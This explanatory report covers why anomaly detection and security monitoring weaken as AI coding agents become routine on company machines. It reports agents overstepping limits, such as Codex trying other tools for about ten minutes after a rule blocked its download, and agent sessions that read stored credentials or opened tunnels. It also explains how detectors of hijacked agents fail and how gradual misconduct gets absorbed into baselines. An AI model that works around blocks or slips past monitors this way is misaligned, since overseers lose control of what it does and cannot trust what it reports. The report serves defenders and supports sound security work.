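# Declining anomaly detection once AI agents are ordinary background activity

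## What does it mean to look for anomalies among AI agents?

Anomaly detection, one of the older ideas in computer security, means recording what normally happens on a system and investigating whatever departs from it. Because it can detect attacks that nobody has described before, organisations also rely on it to notice when an AI agent (software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out) misbehaves or falls under someone else's control. It works only while harmful activity looks different from normal activity. That difference shrinks as agents do more of the ordinary work on a company's machines, because their work involves many actions that used to suggest an intruder.

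AI agents and malware sometimes read stored credentials in the same way. Browsers on Windows encrypt saved logins with a built-in Windows service, and malware that steals logins uses the same service to decrypt them. *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), from the security company Sophos, examines a week of June data from its customers' Windows machines. In one case, a Sophos rule against this kind of decryption fired on a chain of processes that began with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was using an add-on to operate a browser, and one step of the add-on started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to decrypt browser data. Sophos judged the activity "almost certainly benign" but the rule correct to fire. Alerts about credentials were common, with credential rules accounting for more than half of the blocking alerts that agents set off, counted by machine.

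A few years ago, an analyst who saw such an alert at three in the morning would have had good reason to suspect a break-in, because the laptop's owner was presumably asleep. Developers now leave agents to work unattended, so neither the activity nor its timing is strong evidence of a break-in.

### What an agent leaves behind

*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a task. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, edit a file or open a web page. The harness carries out the call, sometimes after asking the user for permission, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then replies again, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

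An agent's model usually runs in a provider's data centre, but its commands often run on the developer's laptop and leave records there. Canale and Soulis (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026) built a tool that finds unapproved agents on Windows laptops, and sorted the traces into six layers: the identity of the software (file name, publisher's signature), the tree of running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files, and the history of past runs. On their test machine, Claude Code left evidence in all six. A home-made agent, written as a short Python script, left evidence in only two: a connection to a model provider and a command shell.

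Login records may not distinguish an agent from the person who started it, because an agent on a laptop generally acts with that person's rights and its logins can carry their name. Tool calls are more informative if the organisation keeps the logs from the agent's harness, since an analyst can then compare a command with the task that led to it. Without those logs, the analyst has only the command and must guess the task.

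Most of this material goes to the security operations centre, the team that receives an organisation's security alerts and decides which to investigate. Its analysts depend on monitoring software. Versions installed on individual machines can monitor system logs, running processes, file access, configuration changes and network traffic, according to *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from NIST, the US standards agency. Microsoft now lets security teams search agent events alongside these older records. Developers outside the security team also watch agents when the harness asks them to approve a command before it runs.

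### Baselines, rules and rates

A baseline is a record of normal activity. NIST defines baselining as monitoring resources to learn their typical patterns of use, so that significant deviations can be detected. According to the research institute SRI, its early system NIDES kept historical profiles of normal behaviour for users, groups, remote hosts and the system as a whole. It also kept a short-term profile of each user's recent behaviour, continuously compared this with the user's historical profile, and raised an alarm when the two differed significantly. Each day it updated the historical profile and gave older data less weight.

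That daily update is sensible because people change jobs and habits. It also means that the system eventually treats whatever an agent does every day as normal.

The alternative is to write rules that describe known attacks or forbidden acts. SRI's textbook example is a rule that flags more than three failed logins, and the Sophos credential rule is of the same kind. Such a rule needs no history of the machine, but the Sophos case suggests that a change in what is normal can still weaken it. Whoever writes a rule against decrypting browser logins relies on an informal baseline, the experience that hardly any legitimate program does this. When legitimate programs start doing it, the rule still matches the same act, but a match is weaker evidence of an attack.

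Both methods assume that malicious behaviour differs recognisably from normal use. Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, trace this assumption to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning. Denning had a single computer in mind, and Gates and Taylor objected that later researchers had applied the assumption to whole networks almost unchanged. The same objection applies to AI agents, this time because the users have changed.

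To judge a detector, one needs to know its hit rate (the share of harmful events it catches), its false alarm rate (the share of harmless events it flags), and the base rate (the share of all events that are harmful). The base rate depends on the detector's surroundings rather than on the detector. Suppose a company's machines produce 100,000 events a day and ten are harmful, a base rate of one in 10,000. A detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches nine of the ten but also flags about 1,000 harmless events, so an analyst who opens an alert at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a harmful event.

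### How ordinary agents have become

Among software developers, agents are now routine. In JetBrains' survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026). These are self-reported shares of developers, so someone who runs one short session a week counts towards the 90%. Other counts are lower, though still above half. Stack Overflow (2026) reported 59% in a smaller poll published in May. Cyberhaven (2026), a vendor that records actual use at its client companies, put developers' use of AI coding assistants at 55.5% in June, down from 60.5% in May. Differences in who answers and in what counts as an agent probably explain part of the gap.

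Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, examined 12,794 projects that developers had started on the code-sharing site GitHub since the end of August 2025. By early April 2026, 71.8% showed traces of a coding agent, compared with 26.5% of a much larger set of older projects. A trace might be an agent's configuration file, or a change to the code that names an agent as author or co-author. One trace is enough, so the figure shows how many projects have used an agent at all. As an estimate for software in general, it misses some use because developers can switch the traces off, but it is also inflated because a great many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, whose makers are unusually keen users.

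The closest measure of how much work agents do is their share of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the newest source, found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public GitHub pull requests in a sample from late November. This figure is a minimum, because some agents do not mark their work and one common way of merging changes removes the marks.

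Security logs, however, record actions, and agents take many of them. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each instruction from a person set off around ten actions on average and sometimes over a hundred, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). An agent's share of the process log on a laptop could therefore be much larger than its share of pull requests. None of these sources directly measures the agent's share of the log, which is the number that matters most for a baseline.

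Adoption is more uneven outside software. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* summarises a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents from May and June 2026, in which 12% said they were scaling up agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. The 10% is far below JetBrains' 90% because McKinsey asked about organisations' deployments, while JetBrains asked individuals what they use. Many agents evidently reach company laptops without a company programme. For now the difficulty is concentrated on developers' machines, and Sophos describes the shift in what counts as normal as "not large yet", though with a clear trend.

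### Three ways detection declines

Detection can decline because statistical methods work less well, because the people watching get less careful, or because an organisation silences the alerts. These causes reinforce one another, since false alarms tire analysts and tired analysts ask for exemptions. They still need separate treatment, because a better statistical model doesn't help if analysts have stopped reading alerts, and even attentive analysts can't investigate an alert that a filter has already closed.

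The statistical decline comes from overlap between the behaviour of agents and that of ordinary software. Programs that hold an encrypted connection to a remote service and run shell commands are common on a developer's workstation, and Canale and Soulis call this activity "the background". They describe "behavioural twins", two programs with the same processes, commands and connection pattern, where one talks to a language model and the other to an ordinary web service. A detector whose only input is behaviour must classify both the same way. In their trial, two simple rules based on process structure and connections flagged every harmless twin along with the agents. The trial covered only 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads on one workstation, and Canale and Soulis concede that richer behavioural evidence, such as timing, might separate real agents from real automation.

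If an intruder's commands match those an agent would issue, an anomaly detector that looks only at commands will flag both or neither. How much detection an organisation loses this way depends on how much agents widen the spread of normal activity, which it can calculate.

Human decline can occur without any change in the detector, when the person who should investigate an alert closes it too quickly. Analysts develop alert fatigue, becoming less careful after many alerts, most of them false. Approval fatigue is the same loss of care in people whom an agent repeatedly asks for permission to act. Agents can easily cause both, because the alerts they trigger are plausible and usually harmless. Elastic, another security company, describes analysts seeing a parent process that looks trustworthy with child processes that look like a classic attack.

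Organisations can also suppress alerts by closing them automatically or exempting an activity from a rule, so that no person sees them. Some of this is ordinary upkeep. Sophos had a rule, more than five years old, against a formatting trick that attackers used to disguise PowerShell commands. Agents write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos adjusted the rule to produce fewer false alarms. The company expects to tune other rules for known agents but leave some unchanged because the activity they detect is risky whoever performs it. Elastic warns against automatically closing serious alerts just because Claude or Cursor, an AI code editor, appears among the parent processes. Such an exemption would cover anything that runs under the agent, including commands from someone who has taken control of it.

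Developers can do something similar on their own computers. Claude Code has a setting called "dangerously skip permissions" that lets the agent act without asking first, so there is no approval step for a person to handle carelessly. The setting appears in both companies' cases.

### What the monitor is looking for

"Misbehaving agent" covers situations that have little in common except the process name, and a monitor may be after any of three.

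An agent may err or exceed its task without an attacker being involved. In one of the Sophos cases, OpenAI's agent Codex tried to download a Python installer using certutil, a Windows utility that attackers often use to fetch files. After a rule blocked the download, the agent tried variations for about ten minutes, then switched to a different Windows utility, which another rule blocked. The file was the genuine installer from Python's own website, but Sophos considers changing tools after a block to be what separates a live adversary from a simple script. Whether the agent overstepped depends on what its user and employer allow, which the process log does not record.

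An agent can be hijacked when an outsider plants instructions in a web page, a document or the description of a tool, and the model treats them as part of its orders. The software is still genuine, and the account and the publisher's signature are still valid, so defenders have to look for evidence in what the agent does next and how badly that fits the task its user gave it.

There may also be no real agent behind the activity. An intruder can give a malicious program an agent's name, or imitate the way an agent works, and hope that analysts dismiss the activity as harmless. It helps to check who signed the file, where it came from, and which service it connects to, but these identity checks are less useful if the intruder starts a genuine agent from a stolen account.

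Older work on intrusion detection named two of the difficulties. SRI noted that masqueraders, people using someone else's account, can go undetected when the real user's behaviour is erratic. It also noted that for misfeasers, legitimate users who abuse their access, abuse is "normal" and so is already part of their profile. An intruder posing as an agent resembles a masquerader using a very erratic user's account, and an agent that oversteps every day resembles a misfeaser. A hijacked agent fits neither description well, because it combines an insider's valid access with an outsider's intentions.

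Real alerts can be hard to classify. On 23 July 2026, Elastic's software recorded a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac in which shells running under the agent sent login credentials to a temporary public web address, opened a tunnel that exposed a local service to the internet, and installed a background job to keep the connection alive. The telemetry was consistent with a developer using an agent to help manage a private dashboard remotely, but also with something more serious. Elastic advises analysts in such cases to keep the alert and record both explanations.

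## Why does detection weaken as agents fill the baseline?

An ambiguous alert, like the one from the developer's Mac, takes up an analyst's time whether or not it turns out to be an attack. Most alerts are harmless because attacks are rare, and agents make attacks an even smaller share of sessions by adding harmless ones. Agents can also change what a harmless session looks like, which in some cases matters more than the extra volume.

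### The base-rate problem

Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real, which statisticians call precision:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

Suppose a company's people and agents produce a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful. A session is one stretch of work that the detector scores as a whole. A detector with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 7.5 harmful sessions on an average day and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alert in 1,300 is real. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add only 2.5 real alerts a day, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones.

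*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers. They produce a million audit records a day, and two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. At Axelsson's target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% would be real if its hit rate were 70%. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real even with a perfect hit rate. The share of real alarms therefore depends mostly on the false alarm rate, and all the anomaly detectors for which Axelsson could find test results had rates at least ten times his target. He didn't expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more audit data and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

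The same calculation gives discouraging results for AI agents. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions in which planted instructions hijack some of the agents. One detector, a simple statistical model that used the tools an agent had called and features such as session length, caught 77% of the hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one. At 0.1%, only four alerts in a thousand would be real. These attack rates are assumptions, since nobody knows how often attackers hijack agents in a typical company. The problem is mostly invisible in published tests because they contain a much higher share of attacks. In eleven evaluations that Abbasi and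 colleagues checked, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases.

The detector's precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the attack rate. It flagged 12% of plain harmless sessions, but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were plain and a third of that, 3.9%, when all were hard negatives. This is probably the closest measurement so far to what Sophos describes on customers' machines, where legitimate agents do things that mostly attackers used to do.

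### A fixed number of alerts

Few security teams can let the number of alerts grow with the number of sessions. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) built a detector for the file-storage company Dropbox around a daily alert budget, because earlier research and Dropbox's security staff both described the work in terms of such a budget. The organisation decides how many alerts it can check, and the threshold rises until only that many remain. Growth in sessions then leads to more missed attacks instead of a longer queue. The budget is even smaller when alerts go to the user. Canale and Soulis warn that a detector that interrupts every software build loses its users' trust within a day.

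The following example shows how much detection can fall when analysts can check only a fixed number of alerts. Suppose a detector scores each session by how unusual it is. Scores for harmless sessions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1. Scores for harmful sessions average 3, with the same spread. Ten sessions a day are harmful, and analysts can check 100 alerts a day, so they set the threshold at the score that about 100 harmless sessions a day exceed.

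With 10,000 sessions a day, a limit of 100 false alarms a day allows 1% of harmless sessions to exceed the threshold, which sets the threshold at 2.33. The detector then catches three quarters of harmful sessions. With a million sessions a day, the same limit allows only one harmless session in 10,000 to exceed the threshold, which raises it to 3.72. This is above the average harmful session's score, so the detector catches only 24% of harmful sessions, although neither the detector nor the attackers have changed.

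If harmless work by agents varies more than harmless work by people did, with a spread of 1.5, the threshold for a million sessions rises to about 5.6, and fewer than 1% of harmful sessions reach it. If the company scores agents against their own narrower baseline, on which harmless sessions have a spread of 0.5, the threshold is 1.86 and 87% of harmful sessions reach it.

| Sessions a day | Spread of harmless scores | Threshold | Hit rate |
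| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 3.72 | 24% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 | about 5.6 | under 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 87% |

The drop from 75% to 24% comes entirely from the fixed limit on how many alerts analysts can check. A company that could check 10,000 alerts a day would keep the old threshold and the old hit rate. The drop also depends on harmful sessions staying rare. If agents cause most of the harm, by making mistakes or overstepping, harmful sessions might multiply along with the harmless ones, from ten to a thousand. More than 90 of the 100 alerts would then be real, but analysts would find only about 9% of the harmful sessions because they couldn't check more alerts.

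The hit rate falls to under 1% only if harmful sessions keep their average score of 3 while harmless scores spread out around them. That figure also depends on the extreme tail of the normal curve, so its exact value is unreliable. The hit rate recovers to 87% only if harmful sessions stay just as far from the agents' own baseline. If whatever makes agents regular also made hijacked agents regular, halving the average and spread of harmful scores, the hit rate would be 24% again. A narrower baseline helps only if harmless behaviour narrows more than harmful behaviour does. Whether real agents vary more or less than people is a separate empirical question.

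A gap of 3 is also generous. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. On the curves in the worked example, a gap of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98. Abbasi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.879 for the detector with the 77% hit rate, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.65 on the same curves. With that gap, the hit rate would fall from 25% for 10,000 sessions to 2% for a million.

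Real scores may not follow the bell curves in the worked example. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of a Claude agent in isolated containers, covering 17 kinds of attack as well as ordinary work, and logged the requests the agent's tools made to the operating system. On the measurements that best separated the groups, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one, and the difference lay in roughly the top tenth of each group. The match is partly deliberate, because the harmless tasks used the same system functions as the attacks, and detectors that combined many measurements could still tell the groups apart to some degree. If real scores look like this, though, a minority of conspicuous attacks stays easy to catch at almost any volume, and the rest are hard to catch even in a small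 company. Growth would then weaken detection less than the worked example suggests, because the detector would have caught fewer attacks to begin with.

### Outside the laboratory

The standard account of why anomaly detection disappoints in practice is Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning had succeeded commercially in areas such as product recommendation and reading printed text, but hardly anyone used it to find anomalies on working networks. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding activity similar to what it has seen but poorly suited to finding novel attacks. Most methods assume a closed world, in which the training examples cover every kind of case the system will encounter. Network traffic also varies enormously, mistakes have serious consequences, and operators can't tell from an alarm what the unusual activity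 means.

All of these objections apply to agents, and the last may apply more strongly than before. Elastic's Claude Code session was clearly unusual, but it was hard to tell what it meant.

Some researchers think Sommer and Paxson's argument is outdated. *Rethinking Data-driven Networking with Foundation Models*, a 2022 reply, cites newer methods built specifically to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It also notes that manufacturers now use machine learning to find defects on car assembly lines, where mistakes are expensive too. The factory comparison is weak for agents because an assembly line makes the same part all day, while a coding agent gets a different task every few minutes.

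Hopper, which Paxson co-wrote, is a better reply. Ho and colleagues wanted to catch attackers who move from machine to machine inside a company. Flagging logins along routes that nobody had used recently would have raised more than 24,000 alerts, because a large company constantly produces rare but harmless logins. They instead specified what such an attacker has to do, which is switch to someone else's credentials and reach a machine that the attacker's original account couldn't. They used anomaly scores only where the logs left it unclear who had made a login. In 15 months of Dropbox data, Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, nearly all of them simulated, with fewer than nine alerts a day.

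Anomaly detection seems to work better when someone has first narrowed down what to look for. But Hopper's particular description of an attack doesn't fit agents well, because a hijacked agent starts with its user's credentials and can do considerable harm without using anyone else's. Ho and colleagues also restricted their claims to attackers who log in by hand.

Another approach combines the weak signals. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports simulations in which detectors learn what is normal for each person, device or service. On their own, these detectors alert far too often, but they become precise when the system gives rare signals more weight and adds up the signals for each identity. This could also help with agents if the system can identify the source of each signal, which is difficult when an agent works under its user's name.

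The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might notice an AI system escaping control, settled on anomaly detection as the most practical way to find previously unseen threats. According to the interviews, however, signatures written by people have historically worked better in cybersecurity.

Tests on agents so far mostly support Sommer and Paxson. None of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a separate collection of agent sessions. Yet one of the designs reached an AUROC of 0.996 when they trained it on AgentDojo itself. The text-based detector had evidently learned incidental patterns in its training data. For instance, the token "2026" occurred in 74% of harmless AgentDrift training sessions and in under 5% of attacked ones.

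One monitor, which Abbasi and colleagues trained on neither collection, did generalize. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, about 90% of its alerts there would still be false with one underlying model and about 68% with another. Judging an action against the task therefore seems to generalize better than judging it against past behaviour, but it still has the base-rate problem.

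### A baseline that absorbs misconduct

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed baseline. A system that keeps relearning its baseline, as SRI's NIDES did every day, compares today's behaviour with recent behaviour that may already include the problem. It detects sudden changes more easily than gradual ones, because each small step looks like ordinary variation.

Even without an attacker, if an agent starts reading slightly more files than its task needs and does so every day, the detector relearns its baseline to include the extra reads. On the worked example's curves, if relearning lowered the average harmful score from 3 to 2, the hit rate at a million sessions would fall from 24% to 4%.

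Axelsson already listed a deliberate version of this problem among the weaknesses of self-learning detectors, where an attacker might train the system to treat the attack as normal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes the same limitation in the statistical baselines of current monitoring tools such as Wazuh and OpenSearch, which handle abrupt deviations well but may lose sensitivity when an anomaly persists. As a partial remedy, it suggests checking whether a human could plausibly have produced the activity, because some automated activity becomes statistically normal but is still too regular or too continuous for a person. That test loses much of its value once a company allows agents to work unattended under their users' accounts, since activity that no human could produce is then often legitimate.

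A baseline can also be bad from the start if the company records it while something is already wrong. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) notes that detectors trained only on normal traffic generally assume the training data are clean. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) measured the effect of leaving attacks in that data. On one widely used network traffic dataset, every model got worse as the share of attacks grew, some much more than others. In another test, the DSEBM model's F1 score, which combines precision and hit rate, fell from 93% to 78%. Some models held up well, including one that re-examines its training data and seems to discard part of the contamination.

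These measurements come from network traffic. For agents, gradual absorption and initial contamination are still inferences, though fairly safe ones, because they follow from how a detector learns its baseline. The size of the effect is unknown. A company that starts recording only after its developers have adopted agents has no earlier, cleaner period to compare with.

### One baseline for people and agents

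Companies rarely switch from people to agents all at once, so for a long time the same log contains activity from both. A single baseline fits neither group, and the more variable group determines the threshold for both.

If just one in ten of the same million sessions come from agents whose harmless scores have a spread of 1.5, while people's scores keep a spread of 1, the threshold has to rise from 3.72 to about 4.64 to stay within 100 alerts. About 98 of those alerts now concern agents, and the hit rate falls from 24% to 5%, even for intruders who use a person's account and no agent. Very regular agents cause problems too. If nine in ten sessions come from agents with a spread of 0.5, almost all the alerts concern people doing slightly unusual work. The threshold is then 3.09 and catches 46% of harmful sessions, although a separate baseline for agents would catch 87% of harmful agent sessions.

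Dropbox avoided this problem for older kinds of automation. Before looking for attackers, Ho and colleagues removed logins that recurred frequently, appeared on at least half of all days and used an account name that belonged to no employee. The security team reviewed about 30 such patterns, which accounted for more than 16 million logins. An agent on a developer's laptop is harder to filter out because its work changes from task to task and its logins can carry the developer's name.

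No experiment in these sources measures how much detection weakens when people and agents share one baseline, so this mechanism, too, is still an inference. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) tested a related question, whether a baseline from one kind of agent fits another. Sanna collected 1,198 sessions from agents running on six models. Half the sessions contained simulated backdoors, hidden manipulations that make an agent leak data when a trigger appears. Detectors trained on one model's sessions classified 92.7% of that model's sessions correctly but only 49.2% of the other models' sessions, which is no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 90.6% when the detector was trained on all six models and given the identity of the model behind each session.

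Other results are more reassuring. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), a detector trained on agents from five models had an F1 score of 0.767 on a sixth it had never seen, only slightly below the 0.793 of a version trained on all six. In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), four models that carried out identical customer-service tasks followed the same sequences of tool calls and differed only in how often they followed each one.

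The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Sanna's detectors relied partly on timing, which differed greatly between models. The order of steps was stable in that study as well. Detectors may therefore work better after a change of model if their baseline records what agents do and in what order, rather than how fast they do it. Training on several models instead of one probably also helps.

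The same signal can also mean opposite things on different tasks. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that quietly fail to finish a job for simulated customers. Failing sessions tended to be longer than successful ones on airline tasks but were slightly shorter on retail tasks, so they fitted separate length and step-count baselines for each domain. They studied failures rather than attacks, but a security baseline that pools unrelated jobs would face the same difficulty.

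### One update, thousands of agents

When a provider updates a model, every agent built on it may start to behave differently at the same time, leaving the baseline out of date. People change their habits too, but seldom all at once.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises good evidence from several studies that behaviour shifts between model versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Providers can put a newer version behind the same name, so customers may not know that the model has changed.

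*Recursive Governance* (2026), which proposes a way of monitoring agents for drift, argues that an update can cause either spurious alarms or a false sense of coverage. Suppose all the sessions in the worked example come from agents on one model. If an update raises every harmless score by 1 and the threshold stays at 3.72, about 3,300 harmless sessions a day exceed it instead of 100. If the update lowers all scores by 1, including those of hijacked agents, about one harmless session a day exceeds the threshold and the hit rate falls from 24% to 4%. The second case is arguably worse, because nobody has a reason to investigate when there are so few alerts.

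None of these studies measured how a real update affects a company's monitor, but Abbasi and colleagues measured a similar effect, that of unfamiliar tools. They kept the detectors' thresholds fixed and hid the names of a growing share of tools, as if the agents had acquired new ones. With every name hidden, the false alarm rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector with the 77% hit rate, and from under 5% to 74% for a detector that reads the sequence of tool calls. Much of the increase was avoidable, since the sequence detector's rate stayed between 5% and 7% when they hid some tool names at random during training. But in a separate test on unfamiliar areas of work, thresholds also failed for a detector that had no trouble with new names.

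Resetting the threshold is of limited help. Abbasi and colleagues reset it using 200 unlabelled sessions from the new area, choosing a threshold that would restore the old number of alerts. The sequence detector then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks. An analyst would have seen a queue of the usual length and had little reason to suspect that most attacks were missing.

*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter response. An organisation would suspend an agent as soon as its model changes, discard the old baseline, and reinstate the agent only after new validation runs. A company with thousands of agents on one model might have to stop them all at every release. It would also need a way to detect releases, because a model can change while its name stays the same.

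## What have AI agents done to security alerts, and how do analysts cope?

Records from security operations centres show that AI agents set off many false alarms, though these are still a small share of the alerts analysts receive. The largest published count comes from Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) examined about 16.9 million alerts from Intezer's customers and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools.

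Fishbein sorted these alerts by what had happened. Noise is legitimate activity that set off a rule, typically one that predates agents. Exposures are real risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off. Intezer's system separately decided what to do with each alert.

| AI-related alerts | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **What had happened** | | |
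| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 |
| Exposure | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Attack | 0.02% | 15 |
| **What the system did** | | |
| Closed automatically | 81.7% | 59,600 |
| Flagged for follow-up | 12.9% | 9,400 |
| Escalated to an analyst | 5.4% | 3,900 |

The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used names such as Anthropic, Gemini and OpenAI as bait, and none came from an organisation's own agent.

Intezer found no hijacked agents among 73,000 alerts, which puts a rough limit on how common they were. When an event never occurs in n trials, statisticians take 3/n as the highest plausible rate, which here is about one alert in 24,000. If detectors flag hijacked sessions more readily than ordinary ones, the rate among all sessions was lower still, and far below 0.1%, the lower of the two attack rates that Abbasi and colleagues assumed. The limit holds only if Intezer recognised the hijackings in its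 alerts. It would have classified a hijacked agent as noise if the agent's commands looked like normal development.

The number of AI-related alerts rose every month, but the study is inconsistent about how fast. Fishbein reports 685% growth (nearly eightfold) from February to June, applying the figure to the AI share of all alerts in one place and to the number of AI alerts in another. Both can be true only if the total number of alerts stayed level. In the conclusion, Fishbein reports an 18-fold rise in six months, which doesn't match 685% unless it covers a longer period. Fishbein also mentions expanding to new customers during the study, which alone would raise the count.

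Intezer has a commercial reason to present alerts as too numerous and too often false for people to handle, but no obvious reason to play down attacks. Its finding of no hijacked agents is therefore probably more trustworthy than its exact figure for the share of alerts that were noise.

The system closed 81.7% of the alerts without an analyst seeing them, although it had judged only 79.8% benign. It therefore closed at least 1.9% of the alerts, or about 1,400, that it had rated suspicious or malicious. Its critical ratings were not very informative either. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts it rated critical. The rule flagged Expand.exe, a Windows program for unpacking files, as a sign of an intruder moving tools between machines, but the cause was a developer's coding agent setting up its shell.

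### Correct rules, harmless causes

Most of these alerts are "benign triggers", meaning that a rule matched exactly the activity it describes, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The term comes from *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which is based on an anonymous survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven security operations centres. Some people may have taken part in both. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives, "but we still have to look at them". When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by a false positive, most of the examples were benign triggers.

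One centre had a customer that sold a table called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off a false alarm. The team couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would contain the same words.

Benign triggers were common long before coding agents. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a US supercomputing facility between 2018 and 2022. At least 49% of the alerts from the last two and a half years were benign triggers, such as the centre's own vulnerability scans or old equipment using weak encryption. Another 27% were failed attacks. The researchers needed help from two of the centre's analysts and a lot of manual work to sort the alerts, and 24% remained unexplained.

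An analyst has to find out why the activity happened to resolve a benign trigger. Improving the rule's accuracy won't help, because the rule is already accurate. One team told Alahmadi and colleagues that it had noticed a huge amount of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them and had no idea what it was. Someone had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. A coding agent can cause the same confusion on every laptop that runs it, because its user often doesn't know which commands it has run.

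This weakens one of the analyst's simplest checks, asking the employee. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity unknown to a machine's user used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over. Now an agent may have run a suspicious command, so the user can truthfully deny running it. Analysts first have to find out whether the person or the agent took the action.

Sophos's telemetry shows how serious harmless agent activity can look. Counted by machine, credential rules accounted for 56.2% of the blocking-rule hits under agents, and rules about running suspicious code came second at 28.8%. In one case, Claude Code closed the browser's processes and started a Python script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also ran a command listing the logins saved in Windows, and Sophos considered that command alone enough to involve an analyst. In another case, Cursor tried to place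 a script in the Windows startup folder. A rule blocked it, and Sophos couldn't confirm what the script was for.

Sophos also has silent rules, which record activity without blocking it. Most of their hits were classed as evading detection (38.5%) or communicating with an attacker's server (34.0%), because agents make network calls and start other programs much as an intruder would. Switching tools after being blocked used to mark a human intruder, but it is no longer a reliable clue, since Codex did the same when a rule blocked its download.

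In the case Elastic recorded on a developer's Mac, alerts began three days before the Claude Code session with the tunnel and the leaked credentials. The first alerts concerned tunnelling and VPN programs, and later ones concerned a script that contacted an analytics service. On the third day, there was a surge of alerts about programs that agents had started, most of them probably routine. An analyst who had closed three days of alerts from this laptop could easily have closed the fourth day's too. No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic put it together from two searches, one starting from a web domain's bad reputation and the other from several alerts on the same machine.

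### Do tired analysts miss attacks?

Security staff have complained about alert fatigue for decades, but few studies have measured whether it makes them miss attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, defines fatigue through quantities that a centre can measure, such as the share of alerts that nobody investigates and the share of harmless events that analysts label malicious. Fatigue begins when at least one of these quantities exceeds what the centre can tolerate. The definition is practical, but it doesn't distinguish fatigue from understaffing, since a centre with too few analysts would leave many alerts uninvestigated even if those analysts were attentive and careful.

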